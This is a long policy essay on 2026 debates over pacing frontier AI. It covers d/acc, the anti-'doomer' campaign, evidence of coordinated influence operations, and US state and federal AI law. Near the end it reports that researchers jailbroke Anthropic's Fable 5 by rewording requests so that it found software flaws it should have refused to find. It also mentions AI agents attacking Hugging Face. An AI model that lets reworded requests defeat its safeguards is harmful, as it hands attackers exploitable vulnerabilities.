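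Critics also distrust the laboratories' motives for supporting pacing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the laboratories may be sincere but notes that a slower frontier would benefit them strategically. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Neither point is evidence about whether pacing would work.

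Competition with China is a more serious difficulty. Leavy (2026) states the objection in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. According to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, Amodei answers that democracies should slow down only by as much as their lead. But Raschka estimates that lead at only about three months, and even counting unreleased models it is probably shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. To gain the remaining time, he would have to hold China back with limits on chip sales, which he supports, or reach an agreement with it.

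Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that pacing at home isn't enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Bauschard complains that Amodei never shows how a slightly better Chinese model would lead to military domination. If Bauschard is right, America could safely slow down by more than its lead.

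Opponents also fear that pacing would never end. Leicht describes pacing as an adjustable speed that rises when people are comfortable with security and falls when institutions can't cope. That is reassuring only if someone says in advance what would justify going faster. Larsen and Dean give the fear some support, because they think a one-year delay is most likely insufficient and want to use it to set up a more durable system. Lifland does say when he would give up on a pause. If China were determined to race whatever happened, he thinks America should resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

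### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Anyone who could slow every laboratory in the world would have enormous power, and Vitalik Buterin takes that danger as seriously as the danger from AI. In *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves and taking special care with advanced AI. He called this position d/acc, for "defensive accelerationism", although the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential".

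Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has made life much better and that delaying it is costly. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and has long warned about AI, he pointed out that the rise in life expectancy over the past century outweighed even the big wars. He used a picture to explain where he disagrees with accelerationists, who imagine a bear chasing a traveller along a single road to a bright castle. Buterin keeps the bear, so standing still is dangerous, but he adds a fork with a dark castle at the end of one branch, so running without looking is dangerous too.

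He treats AI as an exception because he isn't sure it belongs with the printing press and other tools. He thinks it may belong with a much rarer kind of event, in which a more powerful species replaces a weaker one. He put the chance of a terrible outcome, such as extinction, at about 10% in 2023 and 8% or 9% a year later.

He also doubts the accelerationist hope that many competing AIs will keep each other in check. Competition restrains AIs only if their growth doesn't favour whoever is ahead. If two AIs start at 10 and 9 on some scale of ability and both double every year, they reach 80 and 72 after three years, and the leader is still 11% ahead. But if better AIs improve faster, so that an AI at 10 grows by 100% in a year, one at 20 by 200%, and so on, the leader reaches 420 after three years and its rival 261, a lead of 61%. A sudden breakthrough could widen the lead much faster.

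Buterin doesn't think handing control to one organisation is a solution. He told 80,000 Hours that it would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". He would rather speed up defences that don't need a powerful organisation to run them. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would make an engineered disease less deadly, and secure software would make hacking harder. Tools such as Community Notes, which lets users with different views add corrections to posts on X, would help people spot falsehoods without trusting an official.

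In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen also wants safety to advance along with capability, but he is less confident that it will happen by itself. Markets supply the safety that customers notice, such as a chatbot that doesn't insult them, but undersupply protection against disasters that would hit everybody. Safety work can even bring the danger closer, because well-behaved chatbots attract customers, whose money pays for stronger models. Nielsen also worries that science may discover simple recipes for mass destruction. Buterin has tried to address the market problem by donating to defensive projects and promoting new ways to fund public goods, but donations are small compared with the industry's spending.

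It can also be hard to say which technologies are defensive. An air filter has little use as a weapon, but an AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and defenders need time to install fixes. Buterin addressed this need for time in a January 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*. His first choice was legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

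His design tries to prevent abuse. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. This is a clever answer to the fear of a tyrannical regulator. But any one of the three bodies could stop everybody by refusing to sign, and the scheme does little about chips that people already own.

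### Slowing down in order to go faster

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), by the technology writer Venkatesh Rao, applies the soldiers' saying "slow is smooth and smooth is fast" to AI. A careful movement may finish sooner than a hurried one because nobody has to correct it. On this reasoning, someone who wants powerful AI as soon as possible should support pacing.

Self-driving taxis are a good example. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car hit her. California suspended the company's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the business. Its rival Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, still carries passengers.

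The argument depends on how often accidents happen and how long they delay work. Suppose racing to a goal takes five years of work, with a 15% chance each year of an accident that stops everything for ten years. The expected delay is 5 × 0.15 × 10, or 7.5 years, for an average total of 12.5 years. A careful approach might take seven years of work with a 2% yearly risk, which adds an expected 1.4 years for a total of 8.4. But if an accident stops work for only one year, racing is faster, averaging 5.75 years compared with 7.14 for the careful approach.

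An accelerationist can object that the AI industry recovers quickly. The OpenAI incident, for example, did not stop frontier development. But a worse accident might, as the history of nuclear power suggests. A company may also race even when racing slows the industry as a whole, because it alone profits from being first, while a public backlash also hurts its rivals. Accelerationists who accept Rao's slogan therefore have a reason to want rules that bind everyone.

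### Resilience instead of limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital with a new model still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They want to reform institutions, and they call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

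Narayanan and Kapoor explain the advantage of resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request to write an email may not show whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so a rule about the model can't do much. An email filter can stop the message whichever model wrote it. Such defences also work against stolen and foreign models, which American limits on capability don't reach. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, likewise doubts that the debate should be about pacing AI to prevent one.

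Some dangers can arrive before institutions change, and no society can recover from extinction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done so even if the company had not adopted AI. Reform is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. There will probably be time to build defences if that gap persists, but if it closes quickly, building resilience will require the extra time that pacing is meant to provide.

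### What each camp would accept

| Who | What would be enough | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A law requiring outside evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model improves the next, with slowing limited to the lead over China | Voluntary promises |
| Lifland | A pause, then an international agreement to go slowly for many years | A slowdown by the United States alone |
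| Karpf | Inspection and liability that a government enforces | Evaluators whom the laboratories choose and pay |
| Buterin | Liability, with a temporary worldwide cut in computing power held in reserve | Anything that gives one organisation lasting control |
| Venkatesh Rao | Pacing that gets to powerful AI sooner | Delay for its own sake |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Reformed institutions, and defences that work whichever model causes the harm | Limits on capability by themselves |

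Most of those in the table need audited disclosure, though it would fully satisfy almost none of them. An auditor can't enforce a limit on computing power without knowing how companies use it, and a court can't easily hold a developer liable without knowing what the developer's tests found. People who build defences need to know which attacks are becoming possible.

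## How the arguments travelled from online posts to the White House

In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users began mocking people who worry about AI as "doomers" and "decels". By September 2026 the President was calling the same worries a hoax, and the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. A few technology investors connect the Twitter users to the government, and these investors kept the users' hostility but dropped most of the theory behind it.

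### Pseudonyms, then profile names

Guillaume Verdon and his friends got to know each other in late-night voice chats on Twitter early in the Covid pandemic. Many of them worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay sympathetic to effective accelerationism, the movement Verdon announced in May 2022. He admits the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. He thought big companies were teaching engineers to hate themselves, and he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

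An engineer could like that message without believing anything about entropy, so the physics was easy to drop. In 2023 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. The movement gained rich and famous supporters, but the label didn't include the reasoning behind its claim that the universe favours growth.

The label also left out the founders' caveats. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, had insisted that e/acc was not against alignment research and that "reliability engineering is valuable work", but also hoped that the "apocalyptoids" would lose. Accelerationists split about evenly between left and right in an informal poll that The New Atlantis describes. In March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were scaring people into demanding regulation.

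Forbes revealed Verdon's identity that December, against his will. By the end of the month he had given a podcast interview under his own name, and the movement had a public spokesman. The government had also noticed the movement, but disapproved of it. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told a defence conference the same month that moving fast and breaking things was too dangerous an approach to AI.

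### A venture firm, a podcast and a science council

Andreessen's 2023 manifesto based its argument on lives saved and economic growth instead of thermodynamics. Unlike pseudonymous engineers, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), could also pay for political campaigns.

The All-In podcast brought access to the president. Its main hosts are the technology investors David Sacks, David Friedberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, says Sacks did more than anyone to connect the podcast's world to Trump's. Sacks spent a year as Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science council, where Friedberg and Andreessen also sit. In September 2026 Palihapitiya was among those mentioned for a new job running AI policy. Calacanis often criticises Trump, though he agrees with the other hosts about how revolutionary AI is.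 A White House spokesman said that Trump listens to many kinds of experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

In government, the main argument for speed changed again, from saving lives to competing with China. E/acc probably had limited influence on the policy, because Republicans disliked business regulation long before the movement began in 2022. The stronger evidence of a connection is the people involved and their opposition to effective altruism. Andreessen had "e/acc" in his profile in 2023 and a seat on the president's council three years later. The name "e/acc" mocked effective altruism, which few politicians had any reason to attack in 2022. Later political hostility to effective altruism also had other sources. Its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Anthropic, whose early staff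 had many ties to effective altruism, quarrelled with the Trump administration.

The investors did not win every argument immediately. In May 2026 the White House was so worried by Anthropic's Mythos model that it considered reviewing models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compares the mood to "a mild panic". Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that a 90-day review was far too long.

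### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining about its safety culture drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post had 173 million by late September.

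Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Coxon said he could not profit from publicity for Anthropic because he had left before his shares vested.

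He reached so many people partly because the public was already uneasy. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings failed to catch on, but that a year of AI breakthroughs and the attack on Hugging Face had since made people more receptive. Lichtenberg also points to data centres, which majorities had opposed since about February. He describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so 173 million views are not evidence that the danger is large.

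The All-In hosts replied within days, devoting much of their next episode to portraying the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Dario Amodei then published an essay on 12 September asking for slower AI development, and other laboratory heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, also called for a slower pace.

On 14 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, paused an interview at the All-In Summit to take a call from Trump. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and "the whole thing is a hoax". An official Pentagon account then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes Sacks, who calls groups linked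 to effective altruism the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Others attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (21 September 2026) objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. It compares the safety field to the "censorship industry", its term for the people who fought disinformation on social media. It is useful to know whether a tester depends on government money, but its chief executive's opinions on immigration have no bearing on the accuracy of its tests.

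In the same week, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to its work on animal welfare. The adviser also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Some of the ties are real, as Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety, but neither sibling identifies as an effective altruist. Some Democrats in the technology industry also dislike the movement.

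Verdon had tried to explain in his notes why control must fail, but the campaign turned the dispute about AI into one about what kind of American a person is. Only three years earlier, accelerationists had come from both the left and the right. Basu reports that people inside AI laboratories feared that safety warnings would start to count as opposition to Trump.

The campaign may not have persuaded many people. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. A single poll can't show what opinion would have been without the campaign.

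### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (25 September 2026), Tyler Johnston tried to identify the people driving the attacks. He searched X for keywords and, with the help of AI tools, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared each day. The nine included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary.

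Versions of these arguments had been around for a long time, but Johnston found that each one surged right after Coxon resigned. He thinks METR probably became a target because Amodei had asked in his essay for outside evaluators inside laboratories.

The most active accounts had overlapping ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. Johnston names a16z, the All-In podcast and three advocacy groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The first two groups are affiliated with the industry, and a16z funds some of this advocacy. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

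Large budgets do not always buy much influence, however. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that Innovation Council Action appeared in March 2026 with Sacks's endorsement and a claimed $100 million, but started slowly, with a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that flopped.

Johnston chose accounts because they were making these arguments, so his sample can't show how much of the surge would have happened without accounts tied to the industry. A comparison group of accounts with no such ties would help. If they increased their attacks on the same day and by the same proportion, the ties would explain little. Johnston names some frequent posters with no known ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

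Software can also misclassify posts. A keyword search may pick up a post that quotes "doomer cult" to object to it, and whether a post uses a line of attack such as "woke" is partly a matter of judgment. A second person could sort a sample of the posts without seeing Johnston's labels, which would show how often the two agreed.

Johnston also has a stake in the answer. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter accountability of AI companies and is behind Model Republic, so the people under attack are largely his allies. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk. His evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest were prominent in the backlash, but not that anyone directed it.

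### The charge against the safety side

The opposite accusation is older than Coxon's resignation. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in Jordan Schachtel's newsletter The Dossier, later described Humans First, a group with conservative supporters such as Steve Bannon, as a fake grassroots movement built by effective altruists. Schachtel is also a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action.

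Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, applied the charge to Coxon himself in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He first took the story at face value, then concluded that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the laboratories and had chosen his moment with help from a network skilled at handling the media. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. A sincere person can have help with publicity, and someone who feared AI before joining a laboratory may still have learned something there.

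The most detailed version, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), appeared on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown and cites money and careers as evidence. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,300 laboratory employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

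Wang writes that Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Wang also notes that Hedley's colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Anthropic through an intermediary, and that two members of Congress who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure had received donations from Anthropic.

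The letter is Wang's best evidence. Thirteen hundred people signed the same text, so the safety side certainly organised. But the letter's organisers named the two nonprofits openly, and the letter appeared six weeks before Coxon resigned. Some of the career evidence is weak. Adler's former job at the Roots of Progress Institute is a poor reason to suspect him of wanting to slow technological progress, because the institute exists to promote it. The donations may have bought influence, or Anthropic may have given money to politicians who were already working on AI.

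Wang also says that effective altruists made use of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, which is a weaker claim than premeditation. Campaigners on every subject prepare arguments and wait for news that makes people listen, and they can do this without having planned the news.

Shared funders are also common in any small field. Suppose one foundation supports half the groups working on a subject. If five groups are picked at random from that field, the chance that at least two share that funder is about 81%, even if none of the groups have ever spoken to each other. Andreessen's firm likewise funds much of the advocacy on the other side, so Johnston's list of industry ties should be discounted as much as Wang's list of ties to effective altruism.

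### Telling a campaign from a crowd

An observation is evidence of coordination only if it would be less likely without coordination. The next table starts from a 30% suspicion that a group is secretly acting together and applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two chances shown. Each row is a separate case, and all the chances except the 81% are invented for illustration.

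| What an investigator finds | Chance if they coordinated | Chance if they didn't | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surge of posts just after a famous event | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| At least two of five groups share a funder | 95% | 81% | 33% |
| A dozen accounts use nearly the same sentences | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| Posts contain the same hidden payment links | 30% | 0.1% | 99% |

Johnston's timing evidence is weak evidence of a plan. Thousands of people with strong opinions about AI read the same resignation post on the same day, so a surge would be likely whether or not anyone planned it. The same applies to the surge of warnings that the All-In hosts took as a sign of orchestration. A surge that began before the news, or a website registered in advance to discuss it, would be much more suspicious.

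Copied wording is better evidence, especially when several people copy the same mistake. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who had turned against a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Longer shared passages are stronger evidence than short slogans, which people may simply have seen online.

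Payment is the strongest evidence short of a confession or a leaked instruction. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, followed links in posts by more than 80 influencers. The links passed through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign before the reader reached the promoted article. The investigation connects that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose terms promised influencers payment for results such as clicks. It found at least two dozen AI campaigns, many of which attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended chip sales to China. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns promoted Schachtel's articles. Urban Legend declined to comment.

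Other investigations have found fake reporters and fake accounts. In April, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* connected a site that attacked critics of the industry to a consulting firm used by a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited money. The discovery began when one "reporter" asked an officer of Encode for an interview. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced another network to an Israeli influence operation. Posts from fake accounts can't be sincere reactions to the news, so hundreds of these accounts are very good evidence that somebody ran a campaign, though they don't show who paid for it.

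The evidence of covert promotion is therefore stronger on the industry's side than on the safety side. Part of the difference may be because Model Republic investigates the industry much more than it investigates safety groups. Three of the articles promoted through Urban Legend's links took a cautious or pro-safety line, so someone may have paid for those too.

None of this settles what happened in September. The influencer campaigns ran for more than a year, and many of them concerned chips. Nobody has shown what share of the attacks after Coxon's resignation came from these campaigns. The White House and the Pentagon did campaign together, but openly. The memo about Amodei began circulating a week after the Pentagon's slogan, so it can't have started the campaign. Investigators could learn more by checking how many of the links in Johnston's 10,000 posts pass through Urban Legend's tracking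 address, and then doing the same with the posts that spread Coxon's warning.

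## Whether the arguments changed American law and elections

The attacks on AI safety, coordinated or not, affected the law only if they changed what officials decided. This is hard to establish because a governor who says that a bill would hurt innovation may believe it, or may want a respectable reason for doing what a donor asked. It helps to compare the reasons officials gave with who lobbied them, and to ask what else could have led to the same decision.

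### California's veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Roll Call (2024), it would have required developers to disclose how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and would have made them liable for catastrophic damage. They would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Because Congress had passed nothing similar, the bill would have set a national standard in practice. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense industry campaign to defeat it.

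Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered models based on their cost rather than their danger. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as harmful, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict requirements on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Meeting the first objection would mean covering more models, but meeting the second would mean covering fewer uses. He added that the bill might curtail innovation.

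Newsom rejected the broader case against control and, by his own account, objected to a particular rule rather than to oversight itself. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and never mentioned China.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Senior Democrats also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who argued that it would "kill California tech", KQED reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) found that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, but this covered dozens of other policies too, and the amount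 spent on SB 1047 is unknown.

The other explanation is that the bill's opponents had access to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, points out that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. It also suggests that Newsom was thinking about running for president. This is compatible with his stated reasons. Lobbyists usually try to give a politician an argument he can use, and Newsom could use the concern about innovation because Pelosi shared it as well as Andreessen.

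### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump, who called its requirements onerous, cancelled it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A Republican president would probably have cancelled Biden's AI order even if effective accelerationism had never existed. The accelerationists wanted it cancelled, and Marc Andreessen publicly backed Trump in July 2024. But in December 2023, only weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump had already promised to cancel it, and the Republican platform repeated the promise. The day he cancelled it, he also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders on unrelated subjects. Andreessen and his allies may have influenced what replaced the order, since Trump then appointed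 David Sacks and others who shared their views.

The repeal also changed less than its supporters and critics implied. It ended developers' legal duty to report, but the leading laboratories kept submitting models to government testers voluntarily.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This is a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden start-ups and help China. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz favoured the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband money, so that states would lose funding if they kept regulating AI.

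Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version, then abandoned it because she thought it left children, musicians and conservatives unprotected from technology companies. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The Senate vote overstates opposition to the moratorium, because its supporters knew they had lost once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, and even Cruz then voted to remove it. The earlier House vote overstates support for the moratorium just as much, because members were voting on the whole budget bill, which passed by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known that the moratorium was in it.

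Many of the senators who voted against the moratorium had no settled view about frontier AI. Republicans often defend the power of states, and Blackburn's state had a law protecting singers from AI copies of their voices. The vote shows that the argument about a race with China was not enough to outweigh those commitments, at least while Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state laws.

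### California and New York pass lighter laws

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law leaves out SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown switch and its provisions making developers liable for catastrophic damage.

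Newsom's signing of SB 53 supports his claim that he objected to the design of the earlier bill, SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, and companies that had fought SB 1047 put up much less resistance to the new law, which is based mainly on disclosure. The industry did not stop California from regulating frontier AI, but its opposition appears to have made the regulation less strict.

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. However, developers must report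 incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

Hochul said she wanted a common standard for the two states while the federal government lagged behind. Technology companies had lobbied for changes, and she was about to run for re-election. But matching California also lets a company follow one set of procedures, so a legislator who took the complaint about fifty different rulebooks seriously might well have made the same amendments without wanting to please anybody.

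### The December 2025 order against the states

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws, after the Senate had refused to do so. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. Trump also used the order to threaten to withhold some broadband money from states. The order called for a draft federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Trump said that American companies could not win the AI race if they needed approval from fifty states. Sacks had pressed for the order and stood beside Trump when he signed it.

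This is good evidence that the arguments about China and small firms had persuaded the White House, or at least that the White House found them useful. It is also evidence that they were weaker elsewhere. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order depended on judges agreeing with the lawsuits and on states being afraid of losing money. Supporters of pre-emption had tried again that autumn to get it through Congress in a defence bill, and failed.

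Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, so the order did not deter New York from enacting it. The administration also seems to have applied its policy selectively. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI permission to promote state-level regulation despite the order. In November 2026 Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign network, was still asking for a single set of national rules, which suggests that the order had not worked.

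### How a phone call cut a review from 90 days to 30

In spring 2026 the White House prepared an order on AI and cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find software flaws. Under the plan, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, emphasise how mild the plan was. Participation would be voluntary, and the text expressly stated that it created no licensing requirement.

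Trump planned to sign the executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

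Sacks had reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could become compulsory, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Within hours, Trump gave the last of these as his reason for cancelling the ceremony. The calls very likely influenced him, since he had already invited several chief executives and cancelled the day after hearing the objections. Of the decisions made between 2024 and 2026, this one offers the most direct evidence that the arguments changed government policy.

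Access to Trump also mattered a lot, though. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. They had an argument too, and probably more voters, but others spoke to him last. Industry was also divided. Semafor's sources said that OpenAI supported the order, and that Musk and the others succeeded because they could appeal to accelerationists among the officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. By that account, earlier appointments had put people in place who found the argument convincing.

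Twelve days later, Trump signed the order after all. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change is the period of government access, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets at up to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. In it, BGR's managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, says Sacks won the battle but "lost the war", because the government still decides which models count as dangerous and helps choose who gets them early.

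Cooksey is right that the framework survived, but 60 days is a big concession when the best American models are only about three months ahead of the best Chinese open ones. A shorter review gives the testers less time with each model, but also fewer models to examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review of every model would leave the testers with about six to examine at any time, which they may not have the staff to do, while a 30-day review would leave them with about two.

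### The government withdraws a model anyway

The administration signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, and ten days later it forced a company to take its best models off the market.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon's researchers then jailbroke Fable by wording their requests to get past its safeguards, and it identified software flaws that it should have refused to look for. Amazon told the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

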